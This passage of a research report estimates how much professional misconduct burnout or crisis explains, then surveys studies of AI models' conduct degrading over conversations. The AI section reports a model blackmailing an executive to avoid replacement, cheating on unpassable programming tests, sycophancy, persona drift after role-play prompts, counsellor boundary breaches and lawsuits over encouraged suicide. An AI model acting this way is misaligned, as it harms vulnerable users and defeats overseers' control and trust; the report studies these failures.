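The gap can be even larger. *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts*, a review, cites a survey in which 53 per cent of burnt-out doctors reported poor care practices every month, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The odds ratio was 8.3, but the burnt-out doctors were only 2.5 times as likely to report such practices. With 40 per cent of doctors burnt out, the attributable fraction is 74 per cent if calculated from the odds ratio and 38 per cent if calculated from the relative risk. The two ratios are almost equal when the outcome is rare, and *Population fraction of Parkinson’s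 disease attributable to preventable risk factors* explicitly assumes that they are. That assumption is reasonable for sexual abuse but not for unfinished records.

The formula also gives a number even if the state doesn't cause the misconduct. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that someone who ignored this could calculate how much heart disease is attributable to visiting the doctor. Attributing complaints to burnout would be the same mistake if the complaints had caused the burnout.

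### Published figures for doctors and students

Dyrbye and colleagues asked American doctors about five kinds of lapse in the past year, and 47.3 per cent of the doctors were burnt out. The table applies Levin's formula to their counts to estimate the share of lapses that burnout could account for, first assuming that burnout caused the whole difference in lapse rates between burnt-out doctors and the others, then assuming that it caused half.

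| Lapse | Burnt out | Not burnt out | Ratio of risks | Attributable to burnout | If half the excess is causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded something not done, to close a file | 37.4% | 26.6% | 1.4 | 16% | 9% |
| Recorded an examination not done, to justify a bill | 23.0% | 14.4% | 1.6 | 22% | 12% |
| Gave a false reason for a test, so that insurance would pay | 39.8% | 24.2% | 1.6 | 23% | 13% |
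| Did not discuss all treatment options | 34.9% | 18.4% | 1.9 | 30% | 18% |
| Claimed training credit for an activity not attended | 7.2% | 2.8% | 2.6 | 43% | 27% |

The fourth lapse is the clearest case of neglect, but the question was whether doctors had left out options because they were "too busy", so lack of time may explain some of the 30 per cent. The figure for training credit is the highest, which counts against the idea that burnout leads only to carelessness. But only 40 doctors admitted to that lapse, and the true fraction could plausibly be from about 13 to 65 per cent.

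Of all the doctors, 57 per cent admitted at least one of the five lapses. The odds ratio for burnt-out doctors compared with the others was 2.01, after adjustment for age, gender, specialty, working hours, nights on call and practice setting. Correctly converted to a ratio of risks, this means burnout could account for about 14 per cent of the doctors who admitted a lapse. Treating the odds ratio itself as a ratio of risks would give 32 per cent. Burnt-out doctors also admitted more kinds of lapse each, about 1.4 on average compared with 0.9. Counting kinds of lapse instead of doctors raises the share burnout could account for to about 23 per cent, but that figure is unadjusted.

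The result is similar for medical students. The percentages in *Relationship Between Burnout and Professional Conduct and Attitudes Among US Medical Students* imply that burnout accounts for 24 per cent of the students who admitted unprofessional behaviour, or 21 per cent after adjustment.

All these figures come from self-reports. In the retracted meta-analysis, the odds ratios for hospital records were 1.00 and 1.15, which would put the fraction between 0 and 5 per cent. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* describes a two-year study of staff in 31 French intensive care units that found no significant link between burnout and medical errors. Records miss many small lapses, so 0 to 5 per cent is probably too low for neglect as a whole.

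Adding up the fractions of lapses attributed to each state would count some lapses twice. In *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors*, a survey of 7,538 doctors, those most impaired by poor sleep had 2.94 times the odds of reporting a serious error. Adjusting for burnout lowered this to 1.97 times, which halved the excess odds, because many of the badly rested doctors were also burnt out.

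### Starting from the offenders

A second formula, from the epidemiologist Miettinen, starts with people who have lapsed:

attributable fraction = share of offenders in the state × (RR − 1) / RR

The last part is the proportion of these offenders who would not have offended without the state. If the state doubles the risk, that proportion is one half.

Ferguson and colleagues recommend this version when the data allow it, because confounding biases Levin's formula even if the ratio of risks has been adjusted. In their invented example, high blood pressure causes 20 per cent of the cases of a disease, but Levin's formula gives 18.4 per cent. People with high blood pressure also exercise less, so their risk would be above average even if their blood pressure were normal, and lowering it by a third prevents more cases than the formula assumes. In the example of the 1,000 doctors, 55 per cent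 of those who lapse are burnt out, so with a ratio of 1.41 the second formula gives 16 per cent instead of 14. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the ratio.

Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, used the second formula to estimate what share of later misconduct is foreshadowed by unprofessional behaviour at medical school. They compared 235 doctors whom American medical boards had disciplined with 469 who had graduated from the same schools at about the same time. As students, 39.1 per cent of the disciplined doctors had behaved unprofessionally, compared with 19.2 per cent of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 3.0, so the fraction is 0.391 × 2/3, or 26 per cent.

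This estimate is for something closer to a trait than a state, since the behaviour had often occurred decades before the discipline. It is about as large as the estimates for burnout based on self-reports, although the two concern very different lapses. It leaves most of the discipline unexplained, because 61 per cent of the disciplined doctors had no such record as students. A very strong predictor may also account for little if it is rare. Severe irresponsibility as a student raised the odds of discipline 8.5 times, but only 8.5 per cent of the disciplined doctors had shown it, so it accounts for about 7.5 per cent of them.

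### Why counting offenders in crisis is misleading

If 60 per cent of therapists who exploit clients were in a personal crisis at the time, crises would account for less than 60 per cent of exploitation, because some of those therapists will have been in a crisis by coincidence and would have exploited clients anyway.

For rare offences, the second formula reduces to the share of offenders in crisis minus the share of colleagues in crisis, divided by the share of colleagues not in crisis. If 60 per cent of offenders and 20 per cent of colleagues are in crisis, the fraction is 40/80, or 50 per cent. If the offenders' share stays at 60 per cent, the fraction falls to 33 per cent when 40 per cent of colleagues are in crisis, 20 per cent when half are, and zero when 60 per cent are.

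Psychiatric diagnoses need the same comparison. *Professional Boundary Violations by Physicians* (2005) describes 100 doctors whom a clinic evaluated after boundary violations, 53 of whom had had sexual relations with a patient. Of the 100, 52 had a personality disorder, 26 a mood disorder and 17 a substance abuse disorder (8 of them in remission). Another 27 had no diagnosis.

Active substance abuse can therefore explain the misconduct of at most about 9 per cent of these doctors, unless some of the 8 in remission had offended before they recovered. If 3 per cent of doctors in general had an active disorder, the estimate would fall from 9 to about 6 per cent. The upper limit for mood disorders is 26 per cent, but the clinic made its diagnoses after the violations, when the threat of losing a licence may have caused some of the depression.

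Addiction plays a larger part in some other offences. Boards disciplined the doctors in the study by Papadakis and colleagues for 740 violations. The largest category was use of drugs or alcohol, with 108 violations (15 per cent), while 29 (4 per cent) were sexual misconduct. The drug use was often the offence itself, so of course addiction accounts for it.

### Harsh treatment

Estimates for harsh treatment are cruder, because the best surveys report correlations instead of separate rates for exhausted and rested staff. In Tanzanian primary schools, the correlation between teachers' stress and their violence was 0.23. Suppose we count the most violent fifth of teachers as harsh and the most stressed 40 per cent as stressed. If scores follow a bell curve, about 26 per cent of the stressed teachers are harsh, compared with 16 per cent of the others. Stress would then account for about 21 per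 cent of harsh teachers, or 12 per cent if half of the excess risk is causal.

In Tanzanian secondary schools, the links were 0.18 for emotional violence and 0.37 for physical violence, so the same calculation gives 17 and 35 per cent. Halving the excess reduces these to 9 and 21 per cent. Halving is reasonable because difficult classes could explain a little under half of the link in primary schools. But the figures may not apply in schools that reject hitting.

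In Ali and colleagues' survey of interns in Riyadh, the share of misconduct that burnout could account for depends heavily on how burnout is measured. Their scale of unethical behaviour included rudeness and offensive language as well as lying and skipping work. Based on their counts, exhaustion from work accounts for 14 per cent of the interns with high scores on that scale, general exhaustion for 28 per cent, and burnout related to patients for 63 per cent. The last figure is partly circular, because being tired of patients is close to treating them badly. The first two could easily be due to chance.

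### Triggers and joint causes

A crisis may lead only certain people to offend. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 therapists have a strong sense of entitlement, 200 are in a crisis, and 20 have both. Five of those 20 exploit a client, and nobody else does. None of the five would have offended without the crisis, so the attributable fraction for crisis is 100 per cent, even though 195 of the 200 therapists in crisis did nothing wrong. The fraction for entitlement is also 100 per cent, because none of the five would have offended without it either. If all five worked unsupervised and a supervisor would have stopped them, the fraction for isolation is 100 per cent as well.

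The question "was it the divorce or his character?" may have no answer, because both were necessary. Diseases can have joint causes too. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that a heart attack caused by smoking, inactivity and poor diet together counts towards the fraction of cases attributed to each, so the fractions can add up to more than 100 per cent. It describes this as an advantage, because the same case can be prevented in more than one way. Similarly, supervision might prevent an offence even when nobody can cure the therapist's narcissism or save his marriage. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a method that assigns each case to a combination of causes, so that the shares add up to exactly 100 per cent. Applying it to misconduct would require data on state, trait and opportunity in the same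 people.

The fractions of cases attributed to separate causes may not add up to the fraction that removing all of them would prevent, even when no case has two causes. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure doubles the risk for 20 per cent of people and another triples it for a different 30 per cent. Levin's formula attributes 17 per cent of cases to the first and 38 per cent to the second, which total 54 per cent when added before rounding, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44 per cent. The formula treats everyone without the first exposure as having the lowest risk, though some of them have the second. Separate estimates for burnout and bereavement could overstate their combined share of misconduct in the same way.

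Some evidence from medicine suggests that traits and states combine. In *Hope Modified the Association between Distress and Incidence of Self-Perceived Medical Errors*, Hayashino and colleagues followed 836 Japanese doctors. The link between distress and later errors depended on how hopeful the doctors were, and hope is usually a fairly lasting trait. In *Sexual Violation of Patients by Physicians*, DuBois, Walsh and colleagues (2017) analysed motive, means and opportunity in 101 cases of sexual abuse. All the offenders were men, and 85 per cent always examined patients alone. A crisis might supply a motive, but it would seldom be enough without the opportunity.

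Removing a trigger may also only delay an offence. If an entitled therapist would exploit a client during any serious crisis of his own, preventing his divorce may protect clients only until he is bereaved or goes bankrupt. Most people go through several crises over a 30-year career. A fraction calculated for a single year includes delayed offences among those prevented, so it overstates how many victims would be spared in the end.

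### Offenders and victims

The estimates for exploitation so far count offenders, but the number of victims usually matters more. If 66 of 100 offenders have one victim each, as in Gartrell's study, and the other 34 have an average of four, there are 202 victims. If 20 of the single-victim offenders would never have offended without a crisis, and crises made no difference to the repeat offenders, then crises account for 20 per cent of the offenders but only 10 per cent of the victims.

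One extreme offender can change the result again. The sports doctor Larry Nassar molested more than 265 girls and young women over more than 20 years, according to *Preventing Egregious Ethical Violations in Medical Practice* (2018). If one of the 34 repeat offenders had 265 victims, crises would account for only 4 per cent of the victims.

For neglect and minor dishonesty, counting acts instead of offenders may have the opposite effect. Burnt-out doctors admit to more kinds of lapse per person than other doctors do, so burnout probably accounts for a larger share of the acts than of the doctors who commit them.

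### A rough range for each kind of lapse

Some specialists think impairment matters less in grave offences than people suppose. McKinney, in *Serious Ethical Violations by Physicians*, attributes these offences to doctors who put their own interest in sex, drugs or money before their patients. *Preventing Egregious Ethical Violations in Medical Practice* describes such violations as commonly repeated and selfishly motivated. It is by a working group that reviewed 280 cases of sexual abuse, criminal prescribing and unnecessary surgery. The group's ten recommendations include closer oversight and the permanent removal of the worst offenders, but none is about reducing exhaustion. The group also concedes that there is very little data on why these violations happen.

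Simionato and colleagues give burnout more importance, but their claim is about unintentional misconduct, while the working group chose its cases for their gravity.

The ranges below are judgements based on the calculations above. They are not statistical confidence intervals.

| Kind of lapse | State | Share it could account for | Main reason for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect and minor false records | Burnout, fatigue or illness | 5–25% | Self-reports show a link, but hospital records show almost none |
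| Harsh treatment | Stress or exhaustion | 5–30% | The best surveys come from schools where hitting is normal |
| Exploitation | Burnout | 0–5% | Almost no survey has measured both |
| Exploitation | Personal crisis or addiction | 5–30% of offenders, perhaps half that share of victims | Nobody has compared offenders with similar colleagues |

The ranges for neglect and harsh treatment are almost the same, but the evidence for neglect is much better. For exploitation, the range for crises is little more than a guess because disciplinary files and clinicians' accounts differ so widely. Drug theft by addicted staff is an exception and could depend almost entirely on their addiction.

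All these figures assume that the state disappears completely, which no programme could achieve. If a programme reduced burnout among the 1,000 doctors in the example from 40 to 30 per cent, and the true risk ratio were 1.41, the number of doctors who lapse would fall by about 3.5 per cent.

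## Controlled tests of how AI systems' conduct worsens during a conversation

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, cannot have most of the states that might explain human misconduct. Yet in controlled tests, they give worse answers as a conversation goes on, make promises they cannot keep, and sometimes encourage dangerous plans. The main cause seems to be the text of the conversation rather than anything like wear, so starting a new conversation removes the effect at once.

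### Human states that models lack

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it continues a text. Developers set them by training the model on large amounts of writing, and then on examples of how an assistant should behave. The parameters normally stay the same while people use the model, so the ten-thousandth conversation of the day starts from the same parameters as the first.

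A model has no equivalent of sleep debt. Answering questions does not change a model, whereas a nurse is in a different physical condition at the end of a 12-hour shift than at the start. A model also has no body for alcohol or sedatives to affect, and it cannot lose a partner or parent.

A model also doesn't carry strain from one user to the next. It answers each new user as if the previous conversation had never taken place, whereas a therapist who has just spent an hour with a suicidal patient may still be shaken when the next patient sits down.

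Stored memory is a partial exception, because some chatbots save notes on earlier conversations and add them to the text of new ones. A note that the user's father died in March may therefore affect the replies in April. Such a note is more like a therapist's case file than a therapist's poor sleep after the last session, because deleting the note removes its influence.

The text a model works from changes during a conversation. To produce each word or part of a word, the model processes the conversation so far, including its own replies. By the fifteenth turn (a message from the user and the model's reply), the text may be many pages long, much of it written by the model. An early mistake, a promise or the user's growing distress then influences everything that follows. Conversational drift is a gradual change in the model's conduct as the conversation grows longer.

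### Performance lost over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured competence rather than ethics, but their design shows clearly how a growing conversation affects a model. They gave 15 models 600 tasks, such as writing code, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents. Sometimes the model got all the information in one message. At other times, a second model played a user who revealed it piece by piece. For example, the user asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned that Jay needed 60 snowballs, could make 20 an hour, and lost two every 15 minutes to melting.

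When the information came in pieces over several messages, the models' scores fell by an average of 39 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at writing code, for instance, fell from 97 to 68 per cent. Models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95 per cent of their scores, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

If the models were tiring, they should have done worse the longer the conversation lasted. Laban and Hayashi tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 31 tasks, which they divided into two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable as soon as the information was spread over two turns, but dividing it further made little difference, which looks more like confusion than fatigue.

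The researchers also tried repeating the information. The table gives the two models' average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| How the model got the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
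| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

When the user repeated everything in a final message, the model had the same information as in the list. GPT-4o still scored about 14 points lower, and the main difference was the earlier conversation. Earlier text can therefore worsen a model's performance even when the model has all the information it needs. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, proposed full solutions too early, and then relied on those solutions even when they were wrong.

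A user can undo the damage by putting the same facts into a new conversation, which is in effect what the list did. Giving a tired doctor a complete set of notes would not relieve his fatigue.

The models resembled tired people more closely in how uneven their work became, since tired people can also do a task well one moment and badly the next. The models' best attempts were only 16 per cent worse than when they had all the information at once, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. In the models' case, the result probably depended a good deal on whether an early guess happened to be right.

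A wrong answer is not an ethical lapse. The closest human parallel is a doctor who has stopped asking follow-up questions because of burnout, whereas these models often guess from the start of the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models perform worse in these conversations because they misinterpret what users mean, not because they lose ability. They report a method that significantly reduced the decline in performance in a range of models. If they are right, the decline resembles the mistakes of a badly briefed new employee more than those of a worn-out one.

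More capable models did not keep a larger share of their scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, kept 62.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5 per cent. Two models that reason at length before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1 and 60.8 per cent. The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to later models.

### Drift away from the trained character

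During its first training, a model learns to continue the words of almost any character, from a lawyer to a ghost. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In some conversations, the model gradually stops behaving like that assistant.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this drift inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. They used the resulting direction, the "Assistant Axis", to measure how close any reply was to the assistant's usual character.

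Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The replies could be dangerous. One simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and later said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama was cautious at first with a user who was growing attached to it, but endorsed the idea when the user later spoke of leaving the world behind.

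These are selected cases, so they do not show how often drift leads to harm. To test the link more widely, Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations by asking the model to play a character, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful questions. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance from the assistant explained roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The character also mattered, as a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel at about the same distance from the assistant.

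The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Drift in therapy-like conversations therefore seems different from compassion fatigue, although in both cases behaviour worsens after long exposure to someone's distress. A therapist with compassion fatigue is affected by months of earlier sessions, even when her current patient is cheerful.

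The users' messages probably became more emotional as the conversations went on, which would produce drift even if length itself had no effect. Studies of doctors late in the day have a similar problem. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending the model the same message at the second and fifteenth turns.

Routine work, which would be unlikely to restore an exhausted nurse, also brought a model back to its usual character. In one test, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who helped people with insider trading, and it answered unethical requests. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations and practical instructions, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

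Some drift may depend on the length of the conversation itself. Lu and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues on models that had to play a character described in their opening instructions. Within a few turns, the models kept to the character less well because they gave less weight to the instructions as the text grew. Unlike a tired person who forgets instructions, a model still has them in full but uses them less.

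Lu and colleagues tested whether drift causes harmful replies by limiting how far the activations of Qwen and Llama could move from the assistant's usual range, a kind of control that nobody has over a therapist's state of mind. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's character, without making the models worse at tests of knowledge, mathematics and other abilities. In replays of the conversations with distressed users, the altered models suggested contact with other people.

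None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned before it answered. The users were also patients simulated by AI, and real people may not pour out their feelings as steadily.

### AI counsellors under pressure

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested more directly how models behave as counsellors. They used GPT-5.2 to create 50 fictional patients with conditions such as panic disorder, addiction and paranoia. GPT-5.2 then played each patient in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. It also judged each reply and ended the conversation as soon as the counsellor crossed a boundary.

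Boundary violations included guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, acting as a doctor or case manager, encouraging dependence, confirming harmful beliefs, and approving of self-harm. In half of the test, the patient followed a script that began with everyday troubles and became steadily more demanding. In the other half, the patient adapted to the counsellor's replies and pressed on any weakness.

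| Model | Crossed a boundary, scripted patient | Average turn | Crossed a boundary, adaptive patient | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 88% | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 88% | 4.02 |

False guarantees were the most common breach, making up 56.5 per cent of breaches with scripted patients and 48.5 per cent with adaptive ones. Taking on a professional role accounted for about a fifth of breaches and encouraging dependence for about an eighth. Approval of self-harm was much less common but did occur.

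In one case, the patient was a 29-year-old father who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health service. He wanted a private sponsor who would keep everything confidential. Gemini agreed to hold him strictly to account every night, "just between you and me". It had no authority to promise confidentiality, and it admitted that it would not know if he missed a check-in.

The breach rates include conduct that isn't necessarily dangerous. A friend might tell an anxious person that everything will certainly be fine, usually without harm, but Cheng and colleagues count this as a breach because repeated reassurance can make people with panic or obsessive-compulsive disorder less able to bear uncertainty. An AI model also made the judgements, although the researchers checked the conversations of 20 of the patients.

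A longer conversation gives an AI counsellor more chances to cross a boundary, even if it is no more likely to do so at turn 20 than at turn 1. Surveys that ask therapists whether they have ever had sexual contact with a client have the same problem, because therapists who have practised longer have had more chances.

The risk of a breach rose during conversations with scripted patients, though this could be because the script became more demanding. With adaptive patients, the risk was highest near the start. If the risk were the same at every turn, and 87 or 88 per cent of conversations included a breach within 20 turns, the average breach would come at about turn 7. It came at turn 9.2 with scripted patients and at turn 4.6 with adaptive patients.

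Wear does not easily explain the early breaches with adaptive patients. Some patients may have been harder to resist than others, so the longest conversations would have been the easier ones. A better test would include patients who stayed equally demanding throughout and others who never put the counsellor under pressure. If the counsellors still behaved worse late in a calm conversation, length would be a likely cause.

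The models also became too involved, whereas burnout usually makes professionals too distant. They were more like the therapists in Celenza and Gabbard's account who make one exception after another for a suicidal patient. Training on people's ratings of their answers may have taught the models to please. Such training can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

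The AI counsellors crossed boundaries much more often in Chinese than in English. Something like fatigue would not explain the difference, because the same patients put similar pressure on the models in both languages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers often express distress less directly, so the models may miss signs of risk and offer comfort instead.

All three counsellors were 2025 models. Cheng and colleagues did not compare them with earlier or later versions, so the test cannot show whether newer models do better. GPT-5.2 was newer, but it only played the patients and judged the replies.

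### Traumatic stories and an anxiety questionnaire

The closest thing to a controlled test of compassion fatigue in a model used written stories of trauma. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 statements, such as "I am tense", and total scores range from 20 to 80.

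Without a story, GPT-4 scored an average of 30.8, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. When the researchers put a first-person account of trauma, about 300 words long, before each question, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. A story about a car accident raised the score to 61.6, and a military story raised it to 77.2. Neutral texts raised it less than any of the traumatic ones.

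When the researchers followed the story with a relaxation exercise, such as one about a sunset or a winter scene, the average fell to 44.4, still 44 per cent above its level before the story. Two of the exercises had much less effect after the military story and left the score at 70.

These scores resemble the reactions of a therapist who hears a harrowing account and is still tense after a few minutes of calm breathing, but only if we treat the 20 answers as signs of a single state. The researchers sent each question separately, with the story pasted in front of it every time, so GPT-4 had no record of its other answers and no anxiety could build up or fade between questions. A new conversation without the story would have started at about 30.8 again.

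The exposure was also brief, since GPT-4 was given only one story before each answer. The University of Zurich, where some of the researchers work, said in its announcement of the study that the effects in longer conversations were still unknown.

The test measured answers to a questionnaire, not how the model treated users, and a model could report tension and still answer a distressed user kindly. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier research in which anxiety-inducing text made models more biased, which would be a change in conduct, but their own experiment did not test for this. They ran it between November 2023 and March 2024, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

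### Changing a model's representation of desperation

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether activation patterns corresponding to emotions can change how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions and found the pattern typical of each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model did other tasks.

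In one test, the model handled a company's email under the name Alex. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 22 per cent of runs. When the researchers slightly strengthened the pattern for desperation, it did so in 72 per cent. When they weakened that pattern or strengthened the one for calm, it never did. They used an early version of the model because the finished one recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

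The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing a program that worked only for the test cases. It cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed the pattern for desperation, and in about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it.

The researchers changed one activation pattern in a model, kept the task the same, and saw the model's conduct change. This is much stronger evidence of cause than any survey of burnout and misconduct. Changing a model's activations from outside is also the closest equivalent to intoxicating a person, though ordinary users of Claude cannot do it.

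The evidence about ordinary use is weaker. Without interference, the pattern for desperation was stronger in versions of the blackmail test that produced more blackmail, but there were only six versions. It also grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed a programming test, and weakened once a dishonest solution had passed. A doctor under pressure to close thirty files may be similarly tempted to make false entries. The comparison applies only to pressure at work, though, because repeated failure did not tire the model.

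Sofroniew and colleagues found a case that seems closer to the end of a long shift. During a long programming session, Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a substantial part of its budget, and still had work to finish. The pattern for desperation became stronger at that point, apparently in response to the remark about the budget rather than the length of the session. A person near the end of a shift may also hurry because they know little time is left, but they can be tired whether or not they are thinking about the time.

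Other patterns changed how the model treated users. Strengthening the patterns for anger, fear or desperation made its replies harsher, somewhat as a stressed teacher might snap at pupils. Strengthening the one for love made its replies more sycophantic. In one test message, a user said he believed his paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested these were coincidences and explained how he could test the idea. With the pattern for love strengthened, it encouraged him to treat the paintings as a gift. Weakening that pattern made the model less sycophantic but harsher, so more warmth would not necessarily make a safer counsellor.

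Distress did not always lead to worse conduct either. Strengthening the pattern for either sadness or happiness reduced blackmail. Weakening the pattern for nervousness increased it, and the model then showed few moral reservations. Burnout and depression were also linked to conduct in different ways in the survey of American medical students.

These patterns are also much shorter-lived than a therapist's burnout, which persists when the subject changes or the patient goes home. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing at that moment, whether they concern the assistant, the user or a fictional character. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activations, although the model can still use earlier emotional passages because they remain in the text.

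### A functional state or an imitation

One reading of these results is that models have what Sofroniew and colleagues call "functional emotions", patterns that make a model behave as a person with a particular emotion might, whether or not the model feels anything. If so, desperation in a model would be a risk factor for misconduct, as stress may be in a teacher. Developers could monitor the desperation pattern and try to keep it weak.

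The other reading is that the models are imitating distressed people. A model learns from stories, letters and online forums that desperate people do desperate things and that people who have just been ambushed say they are tense. On this reading, the questionnaire scores need no further explanation, because when GPT-4's input contains a first-person account of an ambush followed by the statement "I am tense", agreement is the natural continuation.

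Imitation also explains much of what Sofroniew and colleagues found. The model has similar patterns before developers train it to act as an assistant, and it uses the same ones for any character. Strengthening the desperation pattern may make the model portray Alex as a desperate character, who might resort to blackmail in a thriller.

But the effect goes beyond tone. In one programming task, slightly strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate of cheating from 30 to 100 per cent, though the model's writing showed no clear sign of emotion. An imitation of emotion that changes what a model does can harm users as much as a real emotion would. Because the writing may not reveal the pattern, a developer who looks only for distressed language could miss the cause of the misconduct.

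The two readings are compatible, because a model could acquire a state that affects its conduct by learning to imitate people. They would be easier to tell apart if the patterns affected behaviour in situations where human writing offers no example. Researchers could test this with tasks unlike anything a desperate person has faced, though they would struggle to rule out a similar story in the training data.

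Neither reading settles whether the model feels anything. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" only as a metaphor, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not address subjective experience. *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Luo Lab at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such computations in a model can teach us about those in biological brains. Evidence about how desperation affects Claude is therefore weak evidence about how it affects a doctor.

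## Records of deployed AI systems on long chats, updates and faults

Most controlled tests of AI counsellors use simulated patients. Evidence about real users comes from lawsuits, developers' own reports and chat logs that users donated. Some failures in these records developed within one long conversation. Others began when a developer changed the system, and they affected many users at once.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

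OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, and that parts of the model's "safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

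A conversation does not alter the parameters that store the training, although the word "degrade" suggests wear. OpenAI did not explain the mechanism. Perhaps the safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges, so that a message after hundreds of others is unlike anything the model learnt to handle.

If so, a new conversation should restore the safeguards, but it can also leave the model without the information that the user is suicidal, whereas a therapist who comes back rested still remembers which patients are in danger. OpenAI said it was also working on this problem, so that ChatGPT would still respond properly if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and later opened another.

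The statement is good evidence that the failure happens, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, though the company made it sound rare by stressing that safeguards work in "common, short exchanges".

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusions

OpenAI made the statement as a lawsuit over a teenager's death was becoming public, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to any harm.

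Two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination means that one court manages the cases together, and it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

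On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI failed to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly (PYMNTS, *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*). Lawyers filed three more private suits the same week. Two of them allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis (IT-Online, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*).

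Another suit filed that month concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan to stop taking her medicine and told her not to mention it to her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the claims are unproven. If they are true, the conduct was worse than carelessness, because it removed a chance for her doctor to notice the danger.

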